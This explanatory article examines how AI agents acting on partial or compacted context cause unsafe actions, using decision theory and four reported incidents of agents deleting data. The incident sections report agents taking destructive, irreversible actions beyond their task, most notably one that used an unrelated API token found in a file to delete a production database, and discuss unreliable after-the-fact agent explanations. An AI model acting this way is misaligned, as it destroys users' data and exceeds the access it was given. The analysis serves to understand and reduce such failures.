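# AI agents acting from incomplete or compressed state: how unsafe actions arise and what reduces them

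## What does an AI agent see when it acts?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop to do tasks such as writing code, answering customers, running servers and managing files. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, the result comes back to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. At every step the agent acts on the text it is given, which describes only part of the state of the world. In a long session, that text also omits some of what the agent has already read, because the software around the model shortens old material to make room for new. Most of what is missing is irrelevant to the task, but when it is relevant, the agent can cause harm. For example, it might delete live data that it took for a copy, or break a rule that was left out of a summary.

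Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on its shared cloud drive but leave alone anything that belongs to the legal team. The agent has tools to list folders and to read, move and delete files. The drive holds several million files.

### One step of the loop

The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs its tools and manages its memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes the cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent. A storage agent would work much the same way.

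The harness first builds a prompt, the complete text the model receives. In Codex, this contains general instructions, a definition of each tool, a description of what the agent may do without asking, details of the environment, such as the current folder, and finally the user's request. Software then converts the prompt into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model generates new tokens one at a time. These form either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a short structured request such as "list the folder /shared/archive". The model cannot access the drive itself, so the harness runs the tool call, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again with the longer prompt.

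The result a tool returns to an AI agent is a description, and whoever built the tool decided what it includes. A folder listing shows names, sizes and dates, but not that a payroll program reads the folder every Friday. After a deletion, the tool may return "214 files removed" whether the files were spare copies or the only originals.

The model also carries nothing over from one call to the next except what the harness sends. According to Bolin, every request in Codex is stateless, and each new prompt starts with an exact copy of the old one. An agent's "memory" of earlier steps in a session is the text still in its prompt.

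### When the history outgrows the window

The history is everything the user has told the agent, and everything the agent has done and observed, so far in a session. Each prompt repeats the history, so prompts keep growing. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that it can handle in one step, including its own output. Large models in 2026 had windows of 100,000 to a million tokens. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a million tokens is about 2,500 pages of dense text.

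Tool results can fill a context window quickly. Isabella He's *Context engineering* (2026) demonstrates this for Anthropic's developers with an agent that reads eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each and writes a comparison. By the agent's fifth call to the model, the prompt had reached 335,279 tokens, of which file contents made up 96.3% and the user's task 0.1%. A model with a 200,000-token window would have stopped partway. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, recent Claude models return an error when a prompt is too long, while older ones silently cut it. A storage agent that lists many folders will also reach the limit, but more slowly.

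The harness therefore has to replace older history with something shorter. Here, compaction means any such replacement, though developers often use the word only for summaries. The broader meaning is also used in Inspect, the testing framework of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The compactor is the prompted model or fixed rule that does the shortening.

Under the simplest rule, truncation, the harness keeps the most recent part of the history and discards the rest. OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025) gives code that keeps the last few user messages and everything that followed each of them. In its worked example, a customer reports a blinking red light on a laptop, then mentions that the machine is a MacBook Pro, then sends three more messages. With the limit set at three, the harness drops both the red light and the laptop model, and the agent continues troubleshooting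 a device it can no longer identify. Truncation keeps recent exchanges word for word but removes the oldest text, where the user has often set out the terms of the job.

A harness can also clear old tool results, replacing each with a short placeholder while keeping the dialogue and the record of each tool call. When He cleared two of three file contents from a sample history, it shrank from about 128,740 tokens to 43,060. She describes clearing as lossless because the agent can call the tool again. That is fair for reference documents. For a file on a shared drive, it is true only if the file still exists, nobody has edited it, and something prompts the agent to reread it.

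Summarisation is the most common response in long sessions. A model receives the history H and an instruction p and produces a shorter history, which Cim and colleagues write as Ĥ = LLM(H ⊕ p), where ⊕ means joining the two texts. Ĥ then replaces H. Some services let the developer keep the latest turns word for word and summarise only the earlier ones. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the developer can choose when to compact or have it happen automatically when the prompt passes a set length, so compaction can occur partway through a task. In He's run, it happened after the agent had read the second batch of four documents but before it had recorded a note on them.

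That summary was 2,783 tokens long. She checked it for six details and found the three central to the task but not the three from appendix tables. The test is only an illustration, since it covers one run and searches for strings as short as "18", which could match by accident. Cim and colleagues measured the process more systematically on four openly available models of 8 to 120 billion parameters. The average summary grew from 981 tokens for a 2,048-token input to 3,015 tokens for a 98,304-token input, so its length fell from 48% of the original to 3%. These are shares of tokens, not facts, and a repetitive history might lose little at 3%. More worryingly, when they summarised the same history ten times with each model, the summaries differed in length and content, and they differed more for longer inputs. At 96,000 tokens, the standard deviation of the length was between 43% and 172% of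 the mean, depending on the model (one very long summary among ten can push the figure that high). The histories came from question-answering tests rather than storage tasks, and the models were smaller than those that companies sell as agents. Still, two storage agents with the same history may well act on different summaries of it.

Developers may also be unable to check what a summary has kept. Codex now compacts its context through a service that returns an encrypted item, which an OpenAI engineer describes as preserving the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. A developer cannot read that item to check whether the legal team's files are still marked as off limits.

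An agent can also write notes to memory files outside the context window and read them back later, perhaps in another session. Anthropic offers a tool that lets its models create, read, update and delete files in a dedicated directory. A note can survive any number of compactions, but it affects an action only if the agent wrote it and the text is back in the prompt when the agent acts.

### Partial observability

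Decision theorists have had a model of this predicament since 1965, when Karl Johan Åström described a forerunner of what is now the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The version in Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, has eight parts, which translate into the storage example as follows:

- S is the set of possible states. One state fixes the content of every file on the drive, who relies on it and which programs read it.
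- A is the set of actions, such as listing, reading, moving and deleting.
- O is the set of observations: listings, file contents, success messages, errors.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability, the chance that action a turns state s into state s′.
- Z(o | s′, a) is the observation probability, the chance that the agent then receives observation o.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. It might be a small positive number for space freed and a large negative one for an original destroyed.
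- γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones.
- μ₀ is the probability of each state before the agent has done anything.

The agent sees only observations, never the state itself. It tries to use them to choose actions that maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards.

Partial observability is the condition in which an agent's observations do not determine the true state. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian, 2026) contrasts this with an ordinary Markov decision process, in which each observation reveals the full state and the agent can ignore the past. A folder named "backup" may hold unused copies or data that a live service reads, and the listing looks the same either way. The hidden state consists of the facts that affect an action's outcome and that the agent has not observed, and a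 company's drive contains many of them. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar workspace whose state, with millions of documents plus settings and logs, is too large to write into a prompt even if the agent had permission to read all of it.

An agent can delete the wrong file even when the drive behaves predictably. *BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for agents, treats every transition as deterministic, so that a given action in a given state always has the same effect. Deletion works this way, so an agent can be quite certain what the command does to a file and still be badly wrong about what the file is.

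The formal history is the sequence hₜ = (a₀, o₁, a₁, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) of actions and observations up to step t. For language-model agents it is natural to put the user's instruction at the front, as *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) does. A policy π(a | hₜ) gives the probability of each action after a given history. The belief is a probability distribution over the possible states, given the history:

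bₜ(s) = P(Sₜ = s | hₜ, μ₀)

After each action and observation, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its belief. The belief is a sufficient statistic for the history (a classical result), so an agent that chooses the best action for its current belief loses nothing by forgetting the actions and observations that led to it. In principle, any agent that knows T, Z and μ₀ can therefore replace its whole history with this more compact belief.

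### Where the model fits loosely

A language-model agent has no such substitute and conditions on text instead. Chattopadhayay and Halder write its policy as a chain of three operations: a function φ turns the history into a prompt, the model produces a continuation y, and a parser extracts an action from y. Compaction changes φ. The chain contains no explicit list of possible states and their probabilities. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) notes that many agents leave the model to infer the belief implicitly from the history whenever it reasons about the next action.

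As a result, wording and order can affect an agent's choices when they should not. An agent that lists folder X and then folder Y has the same evidence as one that lists Y and then X, provided nothing changes in between. The two should therefore hold the same belief, but their prompts differ, so the model may choose differently. Chattopadhayay and Halder conclude that an outside program should track the belief and show the model only that. They concede that a complete history contains everything the belief contains, so an agent without an explicit belief will not necessarily act badly. Their method also requires knowing T and Z in advance, which nobody does for a company's shared drive.

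The POMDP model fits even less well for the reward. In a POMDP, the reward function R is a fixed part of the problem, and forgetting cannot change it. The storage agent has no such function, only an instruction to leave the legal team's files alone. This is a standing rule, meaning an instruction that limits how a task may be done and stays in force until someone revokes it. It arrived as text in the history, so a compactor may shorten it along with everything else. Compaction can therefore change what the agent is trying to achieve as well as what it believes about the drive. The classical theory doesn't account for a change in the agent's goal unless one adds the user's wishes to the hidden state.

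### Four gaps

Information can go missing on the way from the world to the history, and again on the way from the history to the prompt. That leaves room for four kinds of gap between the prompt and the facts:

- **A fact never observed.** The agent lists a folder named "backup" but never finds out that the payroll program reads from it.
- **A fact that has since changed.** The agent sees at nine o'clock that a folder is empty, a colleague saves a contract there at ten, and the agent deletes the folder at eleven.
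- **A fact observed and then dropped.** The user exempts the legal team's files in the first message, and the summary leaves the exemption out.
- **A fact kept in distorted form.** The user writes that some files look like duplicates and need checking, and the summary lists them as "duplicates to delete".

OpenAI's comparison of methods lists "context loss" as the typical risk of truncation and "context distortion" as the typical risk of summarising. Summaries also leave things out, so a harness that summarises is exposed to both.

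The gaps also differ in how easily the agent can fill them. It can open a file it has not read, or list a folder again just before deleting it. It can recover a lost user message only if the harness has stored it where the agent's tools can read it. The agent has little reason to check a distorted fact, since the prompt already contains an answer.

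## Why is acting on partial information dangerous?

A gap in the prompt is harmless until the agent takes an action whose outcome depends on the missing fact. The storage agent can be wrong about a folder without doing damage if it only lists and reads files. Whether it should delete the folder depends on how sure it is and how the possible gain compares with the possible loss. The usual example is the Tiger problem, a toy POMDP that Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) worked through in full in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*.

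### Two doors and a tiger

An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Opening the reward's door scores 10, and opening the tiger's door scores −100. The agent can also listen, which scores −1. It then hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85 and on the wrong side otherwise.

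If the agent opens a door at once, its expected reward is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. Suppose it listens first and hears the tiger on the left. By Bayes' rule, its belief that the tiger is on the left becomes

P(left | heard left) = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

Opening the right-hand door is now worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. The agent is 85% sure that this door is safe, and on average it would still lose by opening it. If it listens again and hears the tiger on the left again, the belief rises to

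0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.970

Opening is then worth about +6.7, or +4.7 after subtracting the penalty for two readings. If the second reading had disagreed with the first, the agent would have been back at even odds.

The confidence needed to break even depends only on the stakes. With a gain G and a loss L, opening a door with confidence p that it is safe has an expected reward of pG − (1 − p)L, which is zero when p = L / (L + G). In the Tiger problem, G is 10 and L is 100, so the break-even confidence is 100/110, or 0.909. If L were 1,000, it would be 1,000/1,010, or 0.990. The table gives the expected reward from opening the door that looks safer, before subtracting the penalty for listening.

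| Lead of readings for one side | Confidence | Reward if the tiger costs 100 | Reward if the tiger costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −45 | −495 |
| 1 | 0.850 | −6.5 | −141.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 | −20.5 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 | +4.5 |

Each agreeing reading multiplies the odds of being right by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and opening has a positive expected value once those odds exceed L/G. A loss ten times as large therefore requires odds ten times as high, which takes only one or two more agreeing readings. This small number is enough only because each reading is independent. If the storage agent lists the same folder twice, it gets the same listing, and its odds should not change. To learn more, it has to check something that could be wrong for a different reason, such as an access log instead of a name.

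The agent also needs to know how accurate its listening is. If listening is right only 65% of the time, two agreeing readings justify a confidence of 0.775, and opening the door has an expected value of −14.7. An agent that believes listening is 85% accurate will have a confidence of 0.970 after the same two readings and will open the door, expecting +6.7.

In the original version, the game restarts after every opened door, with the tiger placed at random again. Kaelbling and colleagues computed the best long-run policy, which is to keep listening until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. When they cut the reliability of listening from 85% to 65%, the required difference rose to five. To follow this policy, an agent needs to remember only that difference. An agent that knew only its latest reading would never be more than 85% sure where the tiger was, so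 it could never expect to gain by opening a door.

Even the best policy sometimes ends badly. The agent waits until it has heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other, then opens the other door. It reasons correctly from what it heard, but still opens the tiger's door in about 3% of games.

### The same problem with a folder

Suppose the storage agent finds a folder named "backup" that holds either a spare copy or live data. Deleting a spare copy gains 10 points for the freed space. Deleting live data loses 100 points, or 1,000 if no other copy exists. The agent can also check the folder, which loses 1 point, or leave it alone, which scores 0.

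That last option makes the folder safer than the doors, because the agent can always safely do nothing. But the folder is harder in other ways, because nobody gives the agent figures like the doors' even starting odds and 85% accurate checks. A language model gets such figures, if at all, from what it has learned about folders named "backup" in general. A company that runs its payroll from such a folder is an exception to that pattern.

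POMDPs also don't separate actions that gather information from actions that change the world. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that every action does both, so a robot that drives forward and crashes may learn that it is in a dead end. Similarly, deleting the folder will reveal that the payroll program needed it when the program fails on Friday.

### What one more check is worth

The value of information is the difference between what an agent can expect if it makes an observation before choosing and what it can expect if it chooses now. In the notation of Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, for a belief b and a possible observation o,

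EVI(b) = E[ maxₐ Q(bᵒ, a) ] − V(b)

Here bᵒ is the agent's belief after observing o, and Q(bᵒ, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a and choosing well afterwards. The average is over the observations the agent might make, and V(b) is the expected reward from the best choice without checking. A check is worth making when EVI exceeds the reward lost by making it.

Arora and colleagues prove that EVI is never negative. An agent can always ignore what it sees and do what it would have done anyway, so checking cannot lower its expected reward, apart from any penalty for the check itself. The proof assumes that the agent updates its belief correctly. A language-model agent might misread a long tool result, and every result it reads brings the next compaction closer, so a check has drawbacks beyond the time it takes.

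Suppose the folder's name, age and location have made the storage agent 95% sure that it is a spare copy. Deleting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5, which beats leaving it alone. Should the agent check first? If the check suggests live data, it will leave the folder. With probability 0.05 × 0.85 the check saves live data, worth 100. With probability 0.95 × 0.15 it causes the agent to spare a useless copy, forgoing 10. The value of the check is therefore

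0.05 × 0.85 × 100 − 0.95 × 0.15 × 10 ≈ 2.8

At a cost of 1, the agent should look, even though it is 95% sure and deleting already has a positive expected reward.

A check is useful only if some result would change what the agent does. If the agent is instead 99% sure that the folder is safe to delete, checking doesn't help, because a reading of "live" would only lower the odds from 99 to 1 to about 17 to 1, still above the 10 to 1 needed to delete.

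The value of a check also depends on what other checks can follow it. If the folder has even odds of being a spare copy and each check is 85% accurate, deletion is still worth −6.5 after one check indicates a spare copy. The agent would leave the folder alone whatever that check showed, so a single check is worth zero. Two checks both indicate a spare copy with probability 0.3725, and deletion is then worth 6.7, so the pair is worth about 2.5. The agent needs the second check only if the first indicates a spare copy, so running the checks subtracts 1.5 on average, leaving a net gain of about 1. An agent that evaluates one check at a time would miss this gain because it would never run the first check, though in this case the error is safe because the folder stays in place.

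Some checks are nearly conclusive, such as asking the folder's owner. If a perfect check reduces the payoff by 1, checking first is better than deleting at once when (1 − p) × 100 is more than 1, or when the agent is less than 99% sure. The break-even confidence of 0.909 is therefore too low a threshold for deleting without checking, because between 0.909 and 0.99, deleting at once is better than doing nothing but worse than checking first.

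### Planners that never try to find out

Solving a POMDP exactly is intractable for all but small problems, so researchers use shortcuts. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, gave one of the best known, called QMDP. The planner first works out Q(s, a), the value of each action in each state for an agent that can always see the state. It then averages over its current belief and picks the action with the highest average:

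a = argmaxₐ Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

Some planners account for the agent's current uncertainty but assume that all of it will disappear after the next step. Such a planner never acts to reduce its uncertainty, because it expects to get the missing information without doing anything to gather it. In *Belief space planning assuming maximum likelihood observations*, Platt, Tedrake and colleagues call this a fundamental failing.

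Arora and colleagues illustrate this with a drone that has to find a car on a grid. The drone can climb and see every cell, with a penalty of 2, or move to a neighbouring cell, with a penalty of 1. If it expects to know the car's position after either action, it has no reason to accept the larger penalty for climbing. In their version of the Tiger problem, the right door gives a reward of 100, the wrong door gives nothing, and listening has a penalty of 1. Their formula values listening at 99 and opening a door at 50, so QMDP would listen, although they claim it never would. But it would value listening only as a delay with a small penalty. If it could wait without a penalty, it would do that instead, learn nothing, and keep waiting for the tiger's position to become obvious.

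A language model that commits to an action too early is closer to the most-likely-state approximation, an older shortcut that Platt and colleagues also describe, than to QMDP. A planner using this approximation assumes the most probable state is the true one and takes the best action for that state. If it is 60% confident that the folder is a spare copy, it deletes the folder, for an expected reward of −34. QMDP also never acts just to gather information, but it tends to stall before a dangerous action, while the agent we are worried about goes ahead.

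A language-model agent can reach the same point through its own text. It writes "this is an old backup folder" while reasoning about the next step, the harness adds the sentence to the history, and at later steps the model treats it as an established fact. The behaviour is similar, but the mechanism is different. A language model can look before it acts, and coding agents constantly read files and list folders. Experiments can test how well such models perform when they must decide for themselves whether to look. Some use the Tiger problem itself, including *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025).

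Training can also cause the same fault. Arora and colleagues point out that a policy trained to imitate a planner that can see the state will not learn to gather information, because the planner never needs to. Language models learn partly from records of human work. If an administrator already knew which folder was spare, the record shows a deletion with no check before it. A model trained on many such records might learn to delete without checking, even when it lacks the administrator's knowledge. This is a conjecture, as Arora and colleagues did not study language models.

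### When the action cannot be undone

Information often arrives without the agent seeking it, and the agent can use it if it can still change its decision. Suppose the owner of the "backup" folder is away until Monday and can then confirm what it is. The agent is 95% sure that the folder is a spare copy. Deleting it today is worth +4.5. Waiting until Monday and deleting it only if it is spare is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, minus any loss from the delay.

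The difference of 5 is the expected loss that the agent avoids by keeping its options open. In the 1970s, environmental economists gave the name quasi-option value to the extra value of waiting that comes from being able to learn in the meantime. They were studying decisions such as whether to develop a natural area, where building rules out preserving the area later. If the agent had to decide on Monday with no more information than it has today, waiting would be worth only the same 4.5. An agent that compares "delete" with "never delete" will miss the extra 5, because both options settle in advance whether to delete.

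An irreversible action therefore has a disadvantage beyond its expected harm. This disadvantage disappears if no news is coming, if no news could change the decision, or if the agent can reverse the action. Suppose the agent moves the folder to a recycle bin that frees the space at once, and having to restore it on Monday would reduce the value by 2. Acting today is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 2 = 9.4, almost as much as waiting, provided nothing needs the folder over the weekend. If the payroll program runs on Friday night, restoring the files on Monday does not undo the harm.

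Waiting can also have irreversible consequences. If the shared drive fills up on Saturday and a database stops accepting orders, the company cannot get those orders back. The argument supports whichever option leaves more choices open later, and on a nearly full drive that may mean deleting files.

An agent with several things to do should therefore do the reversible work first. Listing, reading and moving files will reveal facts about the folders it may later delete, without extra steps. However, the classical argument assumes that the agent forgets nothing. In a long session, waiting gives the agent time to observe new facts, but a compactor may drop facts it has already observed. An agent that saves all its deletions for the end may carry them out after the legal team's exemption has dropped out of the prompt.

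### Safe on average or safe in every case

All these calculations need probabilities, and for a company's shared drive the agent has only rough guesses. A stricter rule needs no probabilities and allows an action only if it is safe in every state that the evidence has not ruled out. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, enforce this rule with a shield, a program that removes unsafe actions from the agent's options before it chooses.

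Their shield tracks the belief support, the set of states with a probability above zero. Updating this set requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely they are. The shield allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, some course of action remains that will certainly avoid the forbidden states and eventually reach the goal. It therefore blocks moves into dead ends as well as moves that do immediate harm.

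Carr and colleagues tested the shield in six small simulated worlds. In most of them, an agent on a grid had to reach a goal without hitting traps, running out of fuel or colliding with other robots. The agent trained by trial and error for 5,000 episodes. On average across the worlds, an agent without a shield broke the safety requirement in 3,153 episodes during training and 1,023 afterwards, while an agent with the shield never broke it. Giving the agent the belief support without the shield was not enough to keep it safe. In a world where the agent had to slip past a faster robot, the shield at one point blocked the moves south and east, and the agent scanned the grid instead. The worst-case rule can thus lead an agent to gather information without calculating its value, because ruling out possible states can make blocked actions available again.

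The zero is mathematically guaranteed only if the shield's model includes every transition that can happen. Carr and colleagues had such a model for worlds of a few hundred to a few thousand states, but nobody has one for a company's shared drive.

The rule can also stop an agent from doing anything useful. In the Tiger problem, any reading may be wrong, so the belief support always includes both positions of the tiger. After ten agreeing readings, the odds are about 34 million to one in favor of the position they indicate, but the rule still forbids opening either door. The agent keeps listening, with a reward of −1 each time. Carr and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their tests, where the shield sometimes forbade moves that carried only a tiny chance of a collision. On a shared drive, almost any folder could matter to someone, so an agent that had to rule out that possibility would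 delete nothing.

The expected-value rule errs the other way. Suppose the storage agent deletes 1,000 folders, each with 99% confidence. About ten of them will be live. If each correct deletion gains 10 and each wrong one loses 100, the batch scores +8,900, which is a clear success under the rule. If the true loss is 1,000, the same batch scores −100. The result therefore depends on the agent's guess about the size of the loss. Expected value is also a poor guide when a single loss could ruin the company, since there would be no later gains to offset it. It is a poor fit for standing rules too, because when a user exempts the legal team's files, a large enough expected gain does not make deleting them acceptable.

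Zhang and colleagues take an intermediate position, using a decision rule that considers a set of plausible models instead of a single one. The rule gives weight α to the model with the worst prospects and 1 − α to the one with the best, so an α of 1 is pure pessimism and an α of 0 is pure optimism. In a simplified example, an agent in the Tiger problem has heard two agreeing readings but knows only that listening is either 65% or 85% reliable. Opening the door is worth −14.7 if the reliability is 65% and +6.7 if it is 85%, so the agent should open it only if α is below about 0.31. This pessimism about probabilities is less extreme than the shield's pessimism about states, because even under the worst model, a disaster may be very unlikely. Someone still has to choose α and decide which models are plausible.

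No setting of α helps with a possibility that is missing from every model. If the agent has never considered that a payroll program might read the "backup" folder, that possibility is outside its belief support, so both the expected-value rule and the worst-case rule leave it out and will allow the same deletion.

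## What happens when the agent never saw the decisive fact?

Between July 2025 and September 2026, four users reported that an agent had destroyed files or a database. In each case, the agent ran the destructive command based on a false assumption about its environment, apparently without having seen the fact that contradicted it.

### PocketOS: a storage volume with live data on it

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 it lost its database, and its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in a post the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, 2026). An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes, when it ran into a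 credential mismatch. The agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud provider Railway.

To do that, the agent needed an API token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also authorised every other operation Railway offered to programs, including deleting volumes. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the company's live production database had been deleted, along with the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume. The newest copy elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data.

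The agent apparently assumed that deleting the volume would affect only staging. Crane, for his part, didn't know what the token could do, and he writes that he would never have stored it if he had known.

The deletion also took effect at once because the request came from a program. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company kept it for 48 hours. Another customer had lost a volume after a program's request eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, an employee replied that the documentation described such deletions as permanent. An agent that read the documentation would have learned that it could not undo the request, though it might not have learned whose data was on the volume.

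### DataTalks.Club: a state file that came back

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. He managed its servers with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources according to a written description. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, and its "destroy" command removes the resources listed there.

Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that on 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website onto the same cloud setup. The agent advised him to keep the two projects apart, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5–10 a month. He had also just changed computers and left Terraform's state file on the old one, so Terraform found no record of the existing servers and began rebuilding everything. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process,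 and told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.

While the agent worked on that, Grigorev copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the new resources with the old. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one. Then it gave up on deleting the duplicates one by one and ran "destroy" instead. It said that Terraform had created the resources, so it could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it run. But the state file now listed the live course platform, and Terraform deleted its database, network and servers, along with the automatic snapshots. Two and a half years of students' homework and projects disappeared. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

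The missing state file caused the duplicates, but "destroy" could not have touched the live platform until the old file was added, because Terraform had no record of the platform before then. Fortune (2026) covers only part of this when it attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop that confused the automation about what was safe to delete. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, adds that he was running the agent in a mode that skips permission requests.

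### A test folder that led to live files

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to make eleven repairs to software for analysing historical stock-option data. He told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, ten of the repairs went smoothly. The last required a fresh test environment, so the agent began deleting the old one.

The old environment held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, Windows folders that look normal but lead to another place on the disk, in this case the developer's live working files. The Czech news site Centrum.cz reports in *AI dostala přístup k počítači* that the agent wrote its own Python script for the deletion and designed it not to follow symbolic links, a related kind of pointer. Windows treats junctions differently from symbolic links, so the script followed them. In 103 seconds it deleted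 55,550 files, of which 48,218 were live. It also deleted most of the local version history, leaving an index of 7,221 file paths without their contents.

This agent had apparently considered that a link might lead out of the test folder, since it guarded against one kind of link. It missed a narrower fact than the agents in the other cases did. The guard might well have reassured a reviewer who saw it.

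### A folder that did not exist

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* entry, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as though it had worked, and its moves overwrote all but one file.

The surviving file suggests how this happened. Many move commands treat a destination that doesn't exist as a new name for the file. The first file would then have taken the name meant for the folder, and each later file would have replaced the one before it until only the last was left. The files could have been lost this way without any command intended to delete them. Slashdot relays that Gupta could not find the folder on his desktop and that, after several failed searches, the agent wrote that his files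 were gone.

### How far to trust these accounts

Nearly everything above comes from the people who lost the data. They know what they lost, and in two cases another company has confirmed part of the story. Amazon's support staff told Grigorev that the request they received was to delete everything, and Railway acknowledged that its interface had carried out deletions immediately. The September case has the weakest support because it rests on a Reddit post that no longer exists, and TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* says in its headline that the agent "allegedly" deleted the files.

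Users also have a stake in who gets the blame. Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, while his customers were still working by hand, and accused both Cursor and Railway of marketing safety they did not provide. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that he blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. That may be the right judgment, but where a writer places blame could affect which events the account includes.

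The agents' own explanations call for more caution. When Crane asked his agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether other environments used the volume, and had not read the documentation. Newspapers called this a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised skepticism because some of the details came from the chatbot itself.

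An agent's explanation of an earlier action calls for caution because the agent has only the transcript to go on and writes an explanation that fits it. A different model given the same transcript could produce much the same confession. If the earlier steps included written reasoning, the explanation may draw on it. The question also affects the explanation, since a user who asks "why did you do this?" after a disaster is inviting an admission of fault.

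Some statements in a confession are still useful because a person can check them. The log would show whether the agent requested the documentation before the deletion, but no log of commands can confirm that it "guessed", because that is a claim about why it acted. In Gupta's case, the agent reviewed its own commands and identified the failed folder creation as the cause, an explanation that would be weak evidence on its own. Gupta also published what he describes as the full conversation, which the AI Incident Database links to, so outsiders can check the agent's explanation against it.

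These four cases show that a small unobserved fact can turn a plausible command into a serious loss, even with models that were among the strongest on sale at the time. They don't show how often this happens, because they are failures that made the news and nobody has counted the deletions that went well. Three of the four involved Claude models, but we can't conclude that Claude is more dangerous than its rivals without knowing how much work each company's agents do.

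### The check each agent could have made

In every case, a look at something within reach would probably have exposed the false assumption.

| Case | What the agent took for granted | What was true | A check that would have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deleting the volume affects only staging | The volume held production data | Look up which services use the volume, or ask Crane |
| DataTalks.Club | The state file lists only duplicates | It listed the live platform | Have Terraform print what "destroy" would remove |
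| Stock-option software | Everything under the test folder belongs to the test | 614 folders led to live files | List the folders with their types and targets |
| Gemini CLI | The new folder exists | The command to create it had failed | List the destination before moving anything |

Each of these checks takes one or two tool calls. Under the earlier scoring, the storage agent needed 99% confidence to justify skipping a conclusive check when the penalty for a mistake was 100. With a penalty of 1,000, it would need 99.9%. None of the four agents had grounds for confidence close to that.

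The right check is easier to name afterwards than before the agent acts, when a junction is one of many things that might be odd about a folder. An agent that investigated all of them would never finish, and it won't see any value in checking for a possibility it has never considered.

Some checks work even when the agent suspects nothing in particular, because they show what a command will do. If the September agent had first run its script in a form that printed each path instead of deleting it, the list would have had 55,550 entries, more than seven times the number of files in the test environment. Many of the paths would also have been long and strange. The agent could have caught the problem without knowing what a junction was, as long as it knew roughly how many files to expect and stopped when the number was wrong. Grigorev now does a version of this check himself. He reads each Terraform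 plan and types the commands, and the agent no longer runs Terraform at all.

### Carrying on past an obstacle

In three of the four cases, the agent had just hit an obstacle when it did the damage. The PocketOS agent had found a credential mismatch, Grigorev's agent had reported that it could not continue the cleanup the same way, and Gemini CLI had failed to create a folder. Each then continued towards its goal without establishing what its next actions would do.

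An obstacle is also an observation, and often one that should make an agent less sure of itself. Suppose the storage agent is 95% confident that the "backup" folder is a spare copy, so that deleting it is worth +4.5 if live data would cost 100. It tries to delete the folder and gets an unexpected "access denied". Say this happens with 10% of spare copies and 50% of live folders, since people are more likely to protect data they use. (The figures are invented for the example.) By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

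(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.50) = 0.095 / 0.120 ≈ 0.79

Deletion is now worth about −12.9. An agent that treats the error only as a technical problem and looks for another credential that will get the command through is ignoring the most informative evidence it has seen.

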